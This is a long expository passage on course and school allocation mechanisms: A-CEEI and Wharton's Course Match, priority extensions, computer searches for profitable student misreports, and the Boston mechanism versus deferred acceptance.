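A points auction makes students commit their points before they know the prices. Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI) reverses the order. Students report which schedules they like, and a computer spends their artificial money for them once it knows what each course costs. Budish published the mechanism in 2011, three years after circulating a first version. It has four steps:

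1. Each student reports her preferences over schedules.
2. The university gives each student a budget of tokens. The budgets are nearly equal, and a lottery decides who gets slightly more.
3. A computer searches for a price for each course such that, if every student buys her favourite schedule among those she can afford, the number of buyers roughly matches the number of seats.
4. Each student receives that schedule.

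The student who bid truthfully in the auction won nothing. At the same prices, A-CEEI would have given her the best schedule her 1,000 points could buy. Students don't bid in A-CEEI, so she couldn't have bid too much for one course or too little for another.

### Why the budgets have to differ

Suppose Ann and Bob each take two courses. Course A has one seat, while B and C have plenty and are therefore free. Both students like the pair A and B best, and B and C second. If each has 1,000 tokens, both buy A at any price up to 1,000 and neither can at a higher price, so no price sells the seat to exactly one of them. If Ann has 1,001 tokens, any price above 1,000 and up to 1,001 sells the seat to her alone, and Bob takes B and C.

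In a large class, equal budgets cause larger jumps in demand. Budish considers a schedule whose cost rises from 999 tokens to 1,001. If 300 students with 1,000 tokens each are buying it, all 300 drop it. If their budgets are instead 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, only one student drops it. He proves that any difference between budgets, however small, is enough for the mechanism to work.

Unequal budgets don't guarantee that the market clears exactly, because students want combinations of courses. Another of Budish's examples has four courses with two seats each.

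| Student | Budget | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,203 | A, B and C | D |
| 2 | 1,202 | A, B and D | C |
| 3 | 1,201 | A, C and D | B |
| 4 | 1,200 | B, C and D | A |

To fill the eight seats with first and second choices, two students must get three courses each and the other two must get one each. If students 1 and 2 get their first choices, both take A and B. Student 3 then takes B and student 4 takes A, so A and B have three students each while C and D have one each. The same thing happens whichever two students get their first choices.

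This is why the equilibrium is approximate. To measure the error, take the difference between students and seats in each course, ignoring empty seats in free courses, then square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Budish proves that there are always prices for which the error is at most

$$\sqrt{kM/2},$$

where $k$ is the largest number of courses a student may take and $M$ is the number of courses on offer. For a semester at Harvard Business School, with $k = 5$ and $M = 50$, the limit is about 11. That would allow 11 students too many in one course, or three too many in each of 13, out of about 4,500 seats. The limit doesn't depend on the number of students, so the error becomes negligible as a share of all seats when the school grows.

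The mechanism efficiently assigns the seats that students receive. If reshuffling those seats helped one student and hurt nobody, everyone whose schedule changed would hold one she preferred but could not have afforded. The new schedules would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same seats.

### How it differs from a dictatorship

In the example with one contested seat, the student who drew the larger budget got it, just as under random serial dictatorship. Budish shows that when each student wants only one course, the two mechanisms always give the same allocation, so students can't gain by lying. The mechanisms differ when students take several courses.

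In the earlier example, Ann and Bob choose from four courses with one seat each. Ann ranks them a, b, c, d and Bob ranks them b, a, c, d. Under the dictatorship, whoever goes first takes both a and b. If Ann instead has 1,001 tokens and Bob has 1,000, and the prices are 600 for a, 600 for b, 400.5 for c and zero for d, neither can afford both a and b. Ann buys a and c, and Bob buys b and d, so Ann's extra token gets her c instead of d.

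Random serial dictatorship is equivalent to the same kind of market with very unequal budgets. If students take up to five courses, each student needs six times as many tokens as the student after her in the order. She can then afford five courses, each priced above the budget of anyone after her.

When the largest budget exceeds the smallest by less than a fraction $1/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the maximum number of courses a student can take, a student may still envy someone else's schedule, but removing a single course from that schedule would end the envy. For $k=5$, the limit is 25 percent.

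### Why it is envy-free but for tie-breaking

Let student $i$ have a larger budget than student $j$, and let $x_j$ be the schedule that $j$ receives at prices $p$. Then

$$p \cdot x_j \;\le\; b_j \;<\; b_i.$$

If student $i$'s budget is at least as large as student $j$'s, she could have afforded $j$'s schedule $x_j$. The computer bought her a different one, so by her own report she likes hers at least as much. If $x_j$ includes a course she isn't eligible for, it is worthless to her, so she doesn't envy it. A student can therefore envy only students with larger budgets. The budgets come from a lottery, so the mechanism is EF-TB, and by Azevedo and Budish's theorem it is SP-L.

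The argument requires only that everyone faces the same prices and that nobody's budget depends on her report, so the prices don't have to clear the market exactly.

### How one report can move a price

A-CEEI is still not strategy-proof. Suppose a seminar and a workshop have one seat each. Ann wants only the seminar. Bob wants both, and would choose the workshop if he could have only one. One of them, picked at random with equal chances, has 1,001 tokens and the other has 1,000. The computer starts all prices at zero and raises the price of any course that too many students want.

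If Ann is truthful, only the seminar is contested. Its price rises past 1,000 until the student with the smaller budget drops out. The workshop stays free, so Bob can put his whole budget into the seminar, and Ann has a 50 percent chance of getting it.

Now suppose Ann claims to want the workshop too, though less than the seminar. Both prices rise to about 500, where neither student can afford both courses. The computer then buys Ann the seminar and Bob the workshop. Ann gets the seminar for certain because her false claim raised the workshop's price from zero, leaving Bob unable to afford the seminar after buying the workshop.

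The outcome also depends on which prices the computer finds. Under truthful reports, a price of 600 for each course would have cleared the market too, and Ann would have received the seminar without misreporting.

Ann can do this because she is half the market. Budish proved that the incentive disappears in an idealized market with a continuum of students, where no single report affects any price. If several sets of prices are equally good, the university may choose among them by an overall criterion such as the smallest error, but not by which set gives particular students what they asked for, since their reports would then influence their own prices.

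A simulation of A-CEEI with 1,700 students can therefore reasonably start from truthful reports, but a toy version with ten students might not. Budish assumed truthful reports when he tested the mechanism on the Harvard data, using students' survey answers as their preferences. A-CEEI gave a better distribution of outcomes than the school's draft with students' actual, strategic reports. It did slightly worse than the draft would have with truthful reports, but students had good reason not to report truthfully in the draft.

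### Course Match at Wharton

Wharton replaced its points auction with A-CEEI in the fall of 2013, under the name Course Match. Budish and Kessler report that their laboratory trial with Wharton students helped persuade the school.

Second-year students had a base budget of 5,000 tokens, and first-years had less. A lottery then gave each student a bonus of between 0.1 tokens and 0.1 tokens times the number of students in their group. With 800 second-years, the largest bonus was 80 tokens, or 1.6 percent of the base. Unspent tokens expired at the end of the semester. Budish and colleagues explain in *Course Match* that carrying tokens over would have given students a reason to misreport.

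In 2007 the school told students to study the price history of each course and beware of a "bubble" in the middle rounds. In its slides for Course Match, it instead reminded each student that she was only one of 1,600 and answered "NO!" to the question of whether thinking strategically would help. According to Azevedo and Budish, the administrators did not mind that the new mechanism was only SP-L. The Course Match paper describes the mechanism as strategy-proof whatever other students report, but the reason it gives, that students can't affect prices in a large market, supports only the weaker claim that the mechanism is SP-L.

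Wharton's annual survey asked students to rate the course registration system on a seven-point scale. The table shows the share who answered 6 or 7.

| Question | 2013, auction | 2014, Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| The system is effective | 24% | 53% |
| I was satisfied with my schedule | 45% | 64% |
| The system allows a fair allocation of classes | 28% | 65% |

The first comparison somewhat overstates Course Match's advantage, because 2013 was the auction's worst year. In 2010 and 2011, 43 percent of students had rated the system effective. The other two questions were first asked in 2013, so they have no earlier baseline, and each survey covered a partly different set of students. Budish also holds shares in Cognomos, the company into which Wharton moved the software in 2017.

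Enrolment data are consistent with the survey. From fall 2012 to fall 2013, the share of second-years without a seat in any of the 20 most expensive courses fell from 32 to 13 percent, and the share with seats in three or more fell from 5 percent to zero. Neither the survey nor these figures show whether students reported truthfully, though Budish and colleagues take the high satisfaction as indirect evidence that students managed to express what they wanted.

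### What the original software did after finding prices

Wharton couldn't accept even a small number of overfull courses because its rooms have limited space. For the spring of 2014, seven servers spent 48 hours testing two million sets of prices, and each server's best set still left some courses overfull and others with empty seats. The software therefore had two further stages.

The second stage took the most overfull course, raised its price until at least half of the excess students had dropped out, and repeated this until no course was above its maximum. Budish and colleagues considered the simpler remedy of removing the students who had given the course the lowest scores, but rejected it because scores would then have worked like auction bids, giving students a reason to exaggerate them.

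Raising prices left more seats empty. In the solution that administrators first chose for that semester, the total error rose from 42 seats to 86. The third stage tried to fill the empty seats by giving every student 10 percent more to spend. Second-years went before first-years, and within each year students with the smallest budgets went first, which compensated those who had been unlucky in the budget lottery. Each student could buy a better schedule, but only from courses she already held and courses with empty seats. This stage cut the error to 13 seats.

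It also broke the EF-TB argument. Suppose Ann has 5,080 tokens and Bob has 5,001. After the second stage each has about 100 tokens left, and a 300-token course that both want to add has one empty seat. Bob goes first because his budget is smaller, and he uses his extra 500 tokens to take the seat. Ann may now envy Bob even though her budget is larger, which couldn't happen when both bought their best affordable schedules.

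A mechanism can be SP-L without being EF-TB. Budish and colleagues argued in 2017 that this mechanism is SP-L because errors become a negligible share of seats as the market grows, so the chance that the third stage affects a given student falls to zero. They added that a student could hardly predict which courses would have empty seats. But in 2023, Budish and colleagues, two of them from the 2017 group, wrote that the third stage may have problematic incentives and is not known to be either EF-TB or SP-L.

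The later assessment is safer. Budish's limit on the error applies to the best prices in the first stage, and the second stage can increase the error. Even at Wharton's size, the third stage changed the schedules of 222 of 1,650 students in the fall of 2013 and 147 of 1,700 the next spring. No one has shown that a student could have exploited the third stage, but the proof that A-CEEI is strategy-proof in the large doesn't cover it.

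The 2023 paper introduced a faster algorithm that found exactly clearing prices in every case the researchers tried, so it didn't need the second and third stages. It did this partly by making tiny changes to students' budgets after seeing their reports. Because a student's report could then affect their own budget, the algorithm has to impose the EF-TB condition as a constraint. The original constraint still allowed the profitable lie that the researchers' computer search found, so they strengthened it. A simulation study that assumes truthful reports under "A-CEEI" should therefore specify which version of the software it models.

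### Priorities for undergraduates

Wharton handled seniority by giving second-years more tokens. Undergraduate colleges also give priority course by course, for example to chemistry majors in chemistry courses. Kornbluth and Kushnir extend A-CEEI to course-specific priorities with a mechanism they call the pseudo-market with priorities.

The price of a course for each student depends on her priority level for it. Each course has a cutoff level. Students above the cutoff get the course free, students at the cutoff face a price that some of them may be able to afford, and students below it face a price above any possible budget.

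The computer still needs to find only one number per course. Let $\bar b$ be a number slightly larger than any student's budget, and number the priority levels from 1, the lowest, upwards. If the number for course $c$ is $t_c$, a student at level $r$ pays

$$p_{c,r} = \max\big(t_c - (r-1)\,\bar b,\; 0\big).$$

Each step up in priority earns a discount larger than a whole budget. Suppose budgets are just under 1.1, $\bar b$ is 1.1 and $t_c$ is 1.6. Students at level 1 face a price of 1.6, which they can't afford, students at level 2 pay 0.5, and students at level 3 pay nothing. Because there is still one number per course, the limit on the market-clearing error is the same as without priorities.

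Respecting priorities can make an allocation less efficient. Suppose a physics major wants the last seat in a chemistry course, a chemistry major wants the last seat in a physics course, and each department puts its own majors first. The mechanism can give each student the seat in their own department, although both would rather swap. Kornbluth and Kushnir prove that the mechanism is efficient in a weaker sense, meaning that no reassignment of the same seats can help some students and hurt none while respecting every course's priorities at least as well.

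Students with different priorities face different prices, so the EF-TB argument fails for the student body as a whole. For example, a chemistry major with a small budget may get a course free that a history major with a larger budget can't afford. To prove that the mechanism is SP-L, Kornbluth and Kushnir group students who have the same priority level in every course. Students in a group face the same prices and the same budget lottery, so each could have afforded the schedule of any group member with a smaller budget. The mechanism is therefore EF-TB within each group, which implies SP-L by Azevedo and Budish's extension of their theorem to mechanisms that treat groups differently.

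The proof takes the groups as given, on the grounds that colleges base priorities on observable facts such as seniority and department. This is safe for seniority but less safe for department if students can declare a major to get into its courses, because the theorem covers only the preferences they report.

The theorem also describes what happens as every group grows, but some real groups are small. The university in Kornbluth and Kushnir's simulations had 41 departments. If every department gave priority to its own students and every course favoured seniors, there could be 164 groups, averaging 37 students. A quarter of the courses had 15 seats or fewer. When the cutoff for a small seminar falls among one department's third-years, the price depends on a few dozen reports, so one student can affect it much more easily than one of 1,600 could at Wharton. The assumption that students take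 prices as given is much more plausible for large introductory courses, where hundreds of students share a priority level.

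## A computer search for profitable misreports at three business schools

The proof that A-CEEI is strategy-proof in the large requires far more students than there are possible types, so it doesn't show whether a student in a class of 500 can gain by lying. In a 2023 study, Budish and colleagues looked for such gains using the preferences that students at three business schools had reported. They had a computer try false reports for each student and recorded which ones got her a better schedule.

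The older software was too slow for this search, because the search has to rerun the whole mechanism for every misreport it tries. Budish's first computer search for profitable misreports was limited to markets of two students and four courses.

### Clearing the market with small changes to budgets

Like the old software, the new version raises the price of any course with too many buyers. Each price changes at every step by

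$$p_c \leftarrow p_c + \delta z_c,$$

where $z_c$ is the number of students who would buy course $c$ minus its seats, and $\delta$ is a small step. With a step of 0.0005, a course with 20 students too many becomes 0.01 more expensive, on a scale where a budget is about 1. The old software sometimes changed the price of a single course instead, if that cut the error most. On real data this turned out to slow the search down. Moving all the prices together worked better, even though some steps made the total error worse for a while.

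Most of the improvement came from the budgets. Each student draws an initial budget at random between 1.01 and 1.03. At each set of prices, the computer lists the schedules she would buy at every budget within 0.01 of her draw. It then picks one schedule from each student's list to minimize the total error. If the error is zero, it stops. Otherwise, it changes the prices and tries again.

In one comparison, this method cleared the market exactly in less than a minute, while the old software still hadn't after four hours. The researchers' largest problems, from schools with several thousand students, took less than an hour on an ordinary laptop. Students also did slightly better, judged by their reported preferences. Total utility, weighted by budget, was higher than after the old software's first two stages in 10 of 12 data sets and less than 1 percent lower in the other two.

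Two initial budgets never differ by more than 0.02, so the software can reverse almost any result of the budget lottery by raising one and lowering the other. A student can therefore improve her chance of ending up with the larger budget if she can make the market easier to clear when she has it.

The EF-TB constraint is meant to prevent this. The software may not choose schedules that would leave a student envying anyone with a smaller initial budget. With 3,000 students there are about 4.5 million pairs to check, so the software skips pairs in which envy is impossible and checks the rest in full only every tenth step. These shortcuts made each step about 300 times faster.

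### How the search works

A student's report gives each course a weight, and a schedule is worth the sum of its courses' weights. Timetable clashes rule some schedules out, and any schedule that meets the student's minimum course load ranks above any that doesn't. The search changes only the weights, as follows:

1. Start with the student's actual report and treat it as the truth.
2. For each course, make one false report that multiplies its weight by a fixed factor and another that divides it by the same factor. With 50 courses, this gives 100 false reports.
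3. Run the mechanism five times with each report, and average the student's utility from the schedules she gets, measured by her original weights.
4. If the best false report beats the current one, adopt it and return to step 2. If none does, stop.

The researchers ran the search with factors of 16,000, 800, 40 and 2, and each new run could start from the best lie found so far. Multiplying a course's weight by 16,000 usually puts it ahead of everything else, while a factor of 2 is closer to ordinary exaggeration.

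One step of the search for one student takes 500 runs of the mechanism, so one step for each student in a class of 500 would take 250,000 runs. To save time, the researchers tested misreports by several students in the same run, and they reshuffled the groups so that the effect of one student's misreport would not be attributed to another's.

After five runs, many lies looked profitable only because of good luck in the budget lottery. The researchers ran each of the lies that looked profitable 33 more times, then another 67 if it still looked profitable, and dropped it if the gain was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The remaining lies had to pass the same test in 100 new runs. A lie with no real gain has roughly a 5 percent chance of passing each test, so about one in 400 would pass both.

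A student's possible gain also depends on what she knows, which the study models in two ways. In the first, "resampled randomness", she knows every classmate's report but not the outcome of the budget lottery. In the second, "resampled population", she doesn't know her classmates' reports either. For each run, the computer draws those reports at random, with replacement, from the actual reports, so one real student's report may appear twice and another's not at all. A student in the definition of SP-L is in a similar position.

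The researchers also ran the search on the Harvard Business School draft. If it had found no profitable misreports there, its failure to find any elsewhere would have been weak evidence that none existed.

### Three lies that the search found

The researchers studied individual lies in a simplified version of the data, in which each student wants the five courses with the highest total weight. For each version of the software, they then turned one lie into a story about two students, Alice and Bob.

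The first example has no EF-TB rule. Alice and Bob each want only the last seat in a computer science course. An economics course has a low price, and other students fill it exactly. If Alice and Bob are both truthful, the budget lottery decides who gets the computer science seat. Now suppose Bob falsely reports economics as his second choice. Its price is so low that he will get it unless he spends his whole budget on computer science, and if he gets it, economics will be one student over capacity. The software can avoid this by making Bob's budget larger than Alice's, so he gets the computer science seat even when Alice drew the larger budget.

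Bob is taking a risk. If economics has an empty seat, the software may shrink his budget so that he fills it. But he may end up with enough to buy both courses. The lie therefore helps him on average if economics is nearly always cheap, which he could learn from past prices.

The classic EF-TB rule blocks this lie. If Alice has the larger initial budget and ends up with nothing, she envies Bob's seat, so the software is not allowed to choose that outcome.

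But the rule makes another lie possible. Suppose Alice also wants to do independent research with her adviser, which is free because it is open to everyone. She values the research at 60 and computer science at 40, and wants both. Bob wants computer science most and economics second. Computer science costs 1.020 and economics 0.010. Alice draws a budget of 1.024 and Bob 1.016, and the software can adjust each budget by up to 0.010.

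| | Alice's budget | Bob's budget | Alice gets | Bob gets | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets as drawn | 1.024 | 1.016 | Computer science and research | Economics | One student too many |
| Budgets adjusted | 1.018 | 1.022 | Research | Computer science | Exactly full |

Only the adjusted budgets clear the market, and the classic rule allows them. Alice won the lottery, but Bob got the computer science seat. She reported a value of 40 for that course and 60 for research, which she holds, so by her own report she doesn't envy him.

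If Alice instead reports that research is worth only 30, she appears to envy Bob whenever he has the economics seat and she has only research. The rule then forbids the adjusted budgets, so the software has to keep her budget larger than Bob's and raise the price of economics until one student drops it. Alice gets both courses, which are worth 100 to her. The lie can't hurt her when Bob draws the larger budget, because research is free and she gets it anyway. So she needs to know almost nothing about her classmates to profit from the lie.

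Budish and colleagues had worked on the project for more than a year without foreseeing this lie. It is simple in hindsight, and it is possible only because of a rule they had added to prevent lying.

### The contested version of the rule

The classic rule wrongly compares Alice's research with Bob's seat, since she wouldn't have to give up one to have the other. Budish and colleagues call a course contested if its price is above zero and uncontested otherwise. A student can have an uncontested course whatever else she gets, so it shouldn't count against her claim to a contested one.

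Let $x_i$ be the schedule of the student with the larger initial budget, $x_j$ the schedule of the other student, and $F$ the set of free courses. The classic rule requires

$$u_i(x_i) \;\ge\; u_i(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq x_j,$$

while the contested rule requires

$$u_i(x_i) \;\ge\; u_i(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq x_j \cup F.$$

In the example, $x_j$ is computer science and $F$ contains research. Alice's value of 60 for research alone now has to match the 100 she would get from both courses. It falls short, so the contested rule forbids the adjusted budgets even when she is truthful. She gets the seat when she draws the larger budget, and lying about research doesn't help her.

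Any allocation that meets the contested rule also meets the classic one, so this version of the software is SP-L too. If the software left every budget as drawn, the contested rule would hold automatically, as the classic one does, because adding free courses to a schedule costs nothing. The contested rule therefore restores a protection that A-CEEI had before the software began adjusting budgets.

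Some lies can still help a student. Suppose that Alice has already taken economics and wants only computer science, while Bob wants both courses but prefers economics. If his budget exceeds hers by more than the low price of economics, he buys both and she gets nothing. Alice can claim that economics is her second choice. If she can't get computer science, she takes a seat in economics, which becomes overfull. The software can clear the market by cutting Bob's budget until he can afford only economics, which leaves the computer science seat for Alice. The contested rule allows this because Bob prefers economics to computer science, and economics isn't free, so it counts as part of what he would give up.

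### Results at the three schools

The smallest school had about 150 students and 50 course sections in fall 2021. The other two, which the study calls Ivy Small and Biz, each had about 500 students and 50 sections in fall 2020. The table shows how many students had a profitable lie that passed both tests, with their average gain in utility and its standard error in brackets. The study gives no standard error where only one student had such a lie.

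| School | What the student doesn't know | No EF-TB rule | Classic EF-TB | Contested EF-TB | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Lottery | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0 ± 2.1%) |
| Small | Lottery and classmates' reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0 ± 2.1%) |
| Ivy Small | Lottery | 21 (13.5 ± 3.6%) | 15 (8.5 ± 2.2%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5 ± 3.6%) |
| Ivy Small | Lottery and classmates' reports | 20 (7.4 ± 1.4%) | 11 (4.7 ± 1.0%) | 0 | 117 (20.7 ± 3.0%) |
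| Biz | Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3 ± 4.0%) |
| Biz | Lottery and classmates' reports | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6 ± 2.8%) |

The search easily found profitable misreports in the Harvard draft at every school. In A-CEEI, it found more than isolated cases only at Ivy Small, and only without the contested rule. The isolated cases elsewhere in the table are about as many as chance would produce, and their gains are tiny.

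Budish and colleagues write in their summary that about 7 percent of students at Ivy Small could gain by misreporting when there is no EF-TB rule, but the counts are 21 and 20 out of about 500, which is closer to 4 percent. The average gains cover only the students with a profitable lie. Averaged over the whole class, the gain when students know their classmates' reports is about 0.6 percent with no rule and 0.3 percent with the classic rule, compared with 5 percent in the Harvard draft.

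Knowing exactly what classmates will report matters more in A-CEEI than in the draft. At Ivy Small, the average gain from misreporting in A-CEEI without an EF-TB rule falls from 13.5 to 7.4 percent when the student knows only the general pattern of demand. In the draft, it falls only from 23.5 to 20.7 percent. This fits Budish and Cantillon's proof that a student in the draft needs to know little more than which courses are popular to gain from misreporting.

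The researchers don't know why Ivy Small was different, but they noticed that two of its courses cost more than some students' entire budgets. That would fit the stories about Alice and Bob, in which the price of computer science lies within the narrow range of budgets, so a change of 0.01 decides who gets the seat. Such small changes would affect fewer students at a school where nearly every course costs much less than a full budget. This explanation is only a guess, because it rests on comparing one school with two others.

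The two EF-TB columns at Ivy Small are the most useful part of the table for deciding whether to assume truthful reports. Both versions of the software are SP-L, and both were tested with the same students, courses and range of budgets. Under one version, the search found 15 students who could gain, by an average of 8.5 percent. Under the other, it found one student, who gained almost nothing. SP-L allows both results because it sets no limit on gains in a class of 500. How much students could gain depended on a constraint in the code that a short description of the mechanism would probably leave out.

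### What the search could have missed

The search changes one weight at a time and keeps a change only if it helps on its own, so it misses any misreport in which two changes help together but neither helps alone. It never tries misstating a timetable conflict or a course-load requirement. With five runs per misreport, it may also have missed some small but real gains. In these respects the table gives a lower bound on what a student could gain.

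In another respect, the search overestimates students' ability to find profitable misreports. Even in the model with less information, it can run the real software on realistic classmates any number of times before selecting a misreport, while a student submits one report a term and sees one result. Budish and colleagues describe the search as a highly imperfect stand-in for what real students could work out.

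The study also treats students' reports as their true preferences, although students make mistakes when they report. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, call these mistakes the one major shortcoming of Course Match. In their simulations, asking each student ten extra questions about which of two schedules she preferred raised average utility by 7 to 11 percent. That is far more than the gain from lying averaged over the whole class at Ivy Small, though the two studies measure utility differently.

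Random mistakes probably don't affect the search much, since it depends more on a realistic pattern of demand than on each student's exact tastes. Deliberate lies would be a bigger problem. If a student had already submitted a profitable lie, the search would treat it as her true preferences and might find nothing more for her to gain. The counts would then be too low for the students who were best at manipulating the mechanism.

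The most important gap is that nobody has run the search on A-CEEI with purely random budgets, the version in Budish's theory, because the software for it was too slow. Budish and colleagues suspect that profitable lies would remain in that version, even though all the lies described above work through the budget adjustments. When Alice pretends to want economics, she also raises its price a little, which makes it harder for Bob to afford both courses. Ann won the seminar this way in the earlier example, by claiming to want a workshop. In a class of 500 the effect should be small, but Budish and colleagues could only speculate about how small.

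The sample is also small, at three schools in one term each, and does not include the largest schools. Two of the researchers, Budish and Othman, are founding directors of Cognomos, which supplied the data. To their credit, they published a flaw in their own method, but the favourable result for the corrected version would be more convincing if researchers without a stake in it repeated the search at other schools.

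### Tests of similar mechanisms

An earlier test gave the opposite ranking of the two mechanisms. In 2015 Mason Wright and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik adapted A-CEEI and the Harvard draft to the problem of forming teams, with 17 students who ranked one another. According to Budish and colleagues, the adapted A-CEEI was significantly easier to manipulate than the adapted draft. In a market of 17, one student's report can easily move a price, so this finding doesn't contradict the results for 500 students.

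Wu, in *A Exploration and Extension of the Course Allocation problem*, a thesis from Brown University, tested a procedure similar to the last stage of the original Course Match software, in which students get extra money to spend on courses with empty seats. Wu fixed the prices, repeated this stage several times, and found that every misreport Wu tried left the student worse off. But the test used only a couple of toy examples, and Wu doesn't report how many misreports it covered.

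Scarcity seems to matter in other markets too. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) describes a simulated market for computing capacity that also sets prices by raising them where demand is too high. A search over false reports found a profitable one in 171 of 600 runs, including 89 of the 150 runs with the tightest capacity but only 2 with the loosest. The most common successful lie was to exaggerate all one's values by the same percentage. This would do nothing in A-CEEI, because it leaves a student's ranking of schedules unchanged. But the effect of tight capacity is similar to what one would expect if the two very expensive courses explain the result at Ivy Small.

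A search can find a profitable lie but cannot prove that none exists. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, instead calculated an upper limit on the gain from lying. He studied a market in which workers spend artificial budgets on tasks, such as foster care cases, and everyone has to end up with an equal share of the work. For each simulated worker, he measured the gap between what she got by being truthful and the best balanced assignment she could possibly have had, since no lie could gain her more than that.

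When all tasks counted equally, this limit fell from about 21 percent of the range between a worker's best and worst assignments in a market of 4 workers to 5 percent in a market of 60. When some tasks counted for more than others, it could exceed 50 percent, and it did not fall as the market grew. A high limit doesn't prove that a profitable lie exists. In course allocation, the same calculation would usually give a high limit because it would count every popular course a student missed as one she might have won by lying.

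## Immediate acceptance and deferred acceptance in school and course assignment

School districts usually ration seats by priority instead of points or turns. Each school ranks students by rules the district sets in advance, such as whether a child has a sibling there or lives within walking distance, and a lottery breaks ties. Families submit a ranking of schools, and an algorithm assigns seats using the rankings and priorities. The two main algorithms are immediate acceptance and deferred acceptance. Immediate acceptance, also called the Boston mechanism after the city that used it until 2005, makes each round's offers final. Deferred acceptance, the Gale–Shapley procedure that Sönmez and Ünver adapted for course bidding, keeps offers provisional until the algorithm ends.

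In the first round of immediate acceptance, every student applies to the school she ranked first. Each school admits applicants in order of priority until it runs out of seats or applicants. In the second round, students without a place apply to the school they ranked second, which can offer only the seats it has left. Later rounds continue down the lists in the same way.

Deferred acceptance works as it does for course bidding, except that schools compare students by priority instead of by bid. A school compares each new applicant with the students it is holding and may drop one of those students, who then applies to her next choice.

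Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, give an example with four students and three schools, here called North (two seats), South (one seat) and East (one seat). Ann and Bob like North best. Carol and Dan like South best, and Dan's second choice is North. Carol has the highest priority at South. North's priority order is Dan, Ann, Bob, Carol.

Under immediate acceptance, Ann and Bob take North and Carol takes South in the first round. Dan then applies to North, where he outranks everyone, but it is already full. He ends up at East, his last choice, although he could have had North by ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, North has accepted Ann and Bob only tentatively when Dan applies, so it keeps Dan and Ann and rejects Bob, who goes to East.

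Dan's complaint under immediate acceptance is an example of justified envy, in which a student prefers a school that admitted someone with lower priority. An assignment is stable if no student has justified envy, prefers an empty seat somewhere to what she got, or would rather have no place than the one she got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment, and every student likes it at least as much as any other stable one.

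Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students, as Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 and Alvin Roth in 1982. A late application counts as much as an early one, so a student loses nothing by trying her favourite schools first. Azevedo and Budish classify deferred acceptance as only SP-L because their classification includes markets in which both sides report preferences, such as doctors and hospitals, and the side that receives applications can sometimes gain by lying. In school choice, the district sets the priorities and only the students report.

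### The same lie under both mechanisms

Suppose schools A, B and C each have seats for a third of the students, and no student has priority at any school, so a lottery breaks ties. Everyone likes C least. Sixty percent of students rank A first and 40 percent rank B first. One student who prefers A values it at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0.

Under immediate acceptance, A and B both fill in the first round, so anyone who misses her first choice gets C. If the student ranks A first, her chance of a seat there is 56 percent (one third divided by 60 percent), and her expected value is 0.56. If she ranks B first, her chance of a seat there is 83 percent (one third divided by 40 percent), and her expected value is 0.75.

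A larger market doesn't remove her incentive to misreport. With 30 students, her switch makes her the 13th applicant for ten seats at B, and she expects 0.69, while with 300 students she expects 0.74. Azevedo and Budish use a similar example to prove that the Boston mechanism is not SP-L. In their example, the more popular school admits a quarter of those who rank it first and the other school admits half, so a student should rank the popular school first only if she values it at least twice as much as the other.

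Deferred acceptance with a single lottery and no priorities gives the same result as random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in the order of their lottery numbers. A fills when 56 percent of students have chosen, and B fills when 67 percent have.

| Mechanism | She ranks A first | She ranks B first |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | A with chance 56%, otherwise C: worth 0.56 | B with chance 83%, otherwise C: worth 0.75 |
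| Deferred acceptance | A with chance 56%, B with chance 11%, otherwise C: worth 0.66 | B with chance 67%, otherwise C: worth 0.60 |

Ranking B first now lowers her expected utility by 0.06. If her number is among the best 56 percent, the lie gets her B instead of A. With any worse number, the lie changes nothing, because a student whom A rejects still competes for B on equal terms.

### What families in Boston did

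Boston's school guide openly advised parents to choose strategically, telling them to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance of getting their first choice. A volunteer organisation, the West Zone Parents Group, suggested that parents either put an undersubscribed school first, or put a popular school first and a less popular one second for safety.

In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues studied the rankings that families submitted for 2001–02. They didn't know the families' true preferences, so they looked for a mistake they could identify without them, which was ranking an overdemanded school second. A school is overdemanded if more students rank it first than it has seats. It always fills in the first round, so a family that ranks it second cannot get a seat through that choice and delays its application to the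 next school on its list.

Many families seem to have understood this. The Lyndon elementary school, with 50 places, was the first choice of 151 students but the second choice of only 45. The Quincy school, with 112 places, was the first choice of 187 students but the second choice of only 35. Across elementary schools, this gap was larger the more oversubscribed a school had been the year before. The pattern could partly reflect taste, for example if a school appealed only to its neighbours, but many of those who ranked the Lyndon first lived some distance away.

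Other families did not adjust. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 ranked overdemanded schools first and second, and 782 of these got no place. If they had dropped the second school from their lists, 63 of the 782 would have got into a school they had ranked. The mistake was especially common at schools that admitted children from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 students ranked it first, but another 536 ranked it second. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that these families lacked the support of a neighbourhood parents' group.

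The count of 63 students is small, and it comes from a reconstruction of the assignment that differed from the official one for 6 to 8 percent of students, depending on the grade. But it covers only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. Among ninth-graders, 204 students made this mistake and were left without a place, and dropping the second school would have placed 46 of them.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also ran other mechanisms on the lists that families had submitted under the old one. The Boston mechanism gave 77.9 percent of elementary pupils their stated first choice, against 73.7 percent for deferred acceptance. This comparison makes the Boston mechanism look better than it is, because a family that gives up on its favourite school and ranks a safe one first is counted as getting its first choice when it gets the safe one. The researchers ran the comparison to check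 that the change would do no great harm if families took years to stop strategizing.

The school committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategize or who strategize badly.

### Honest and strategic families

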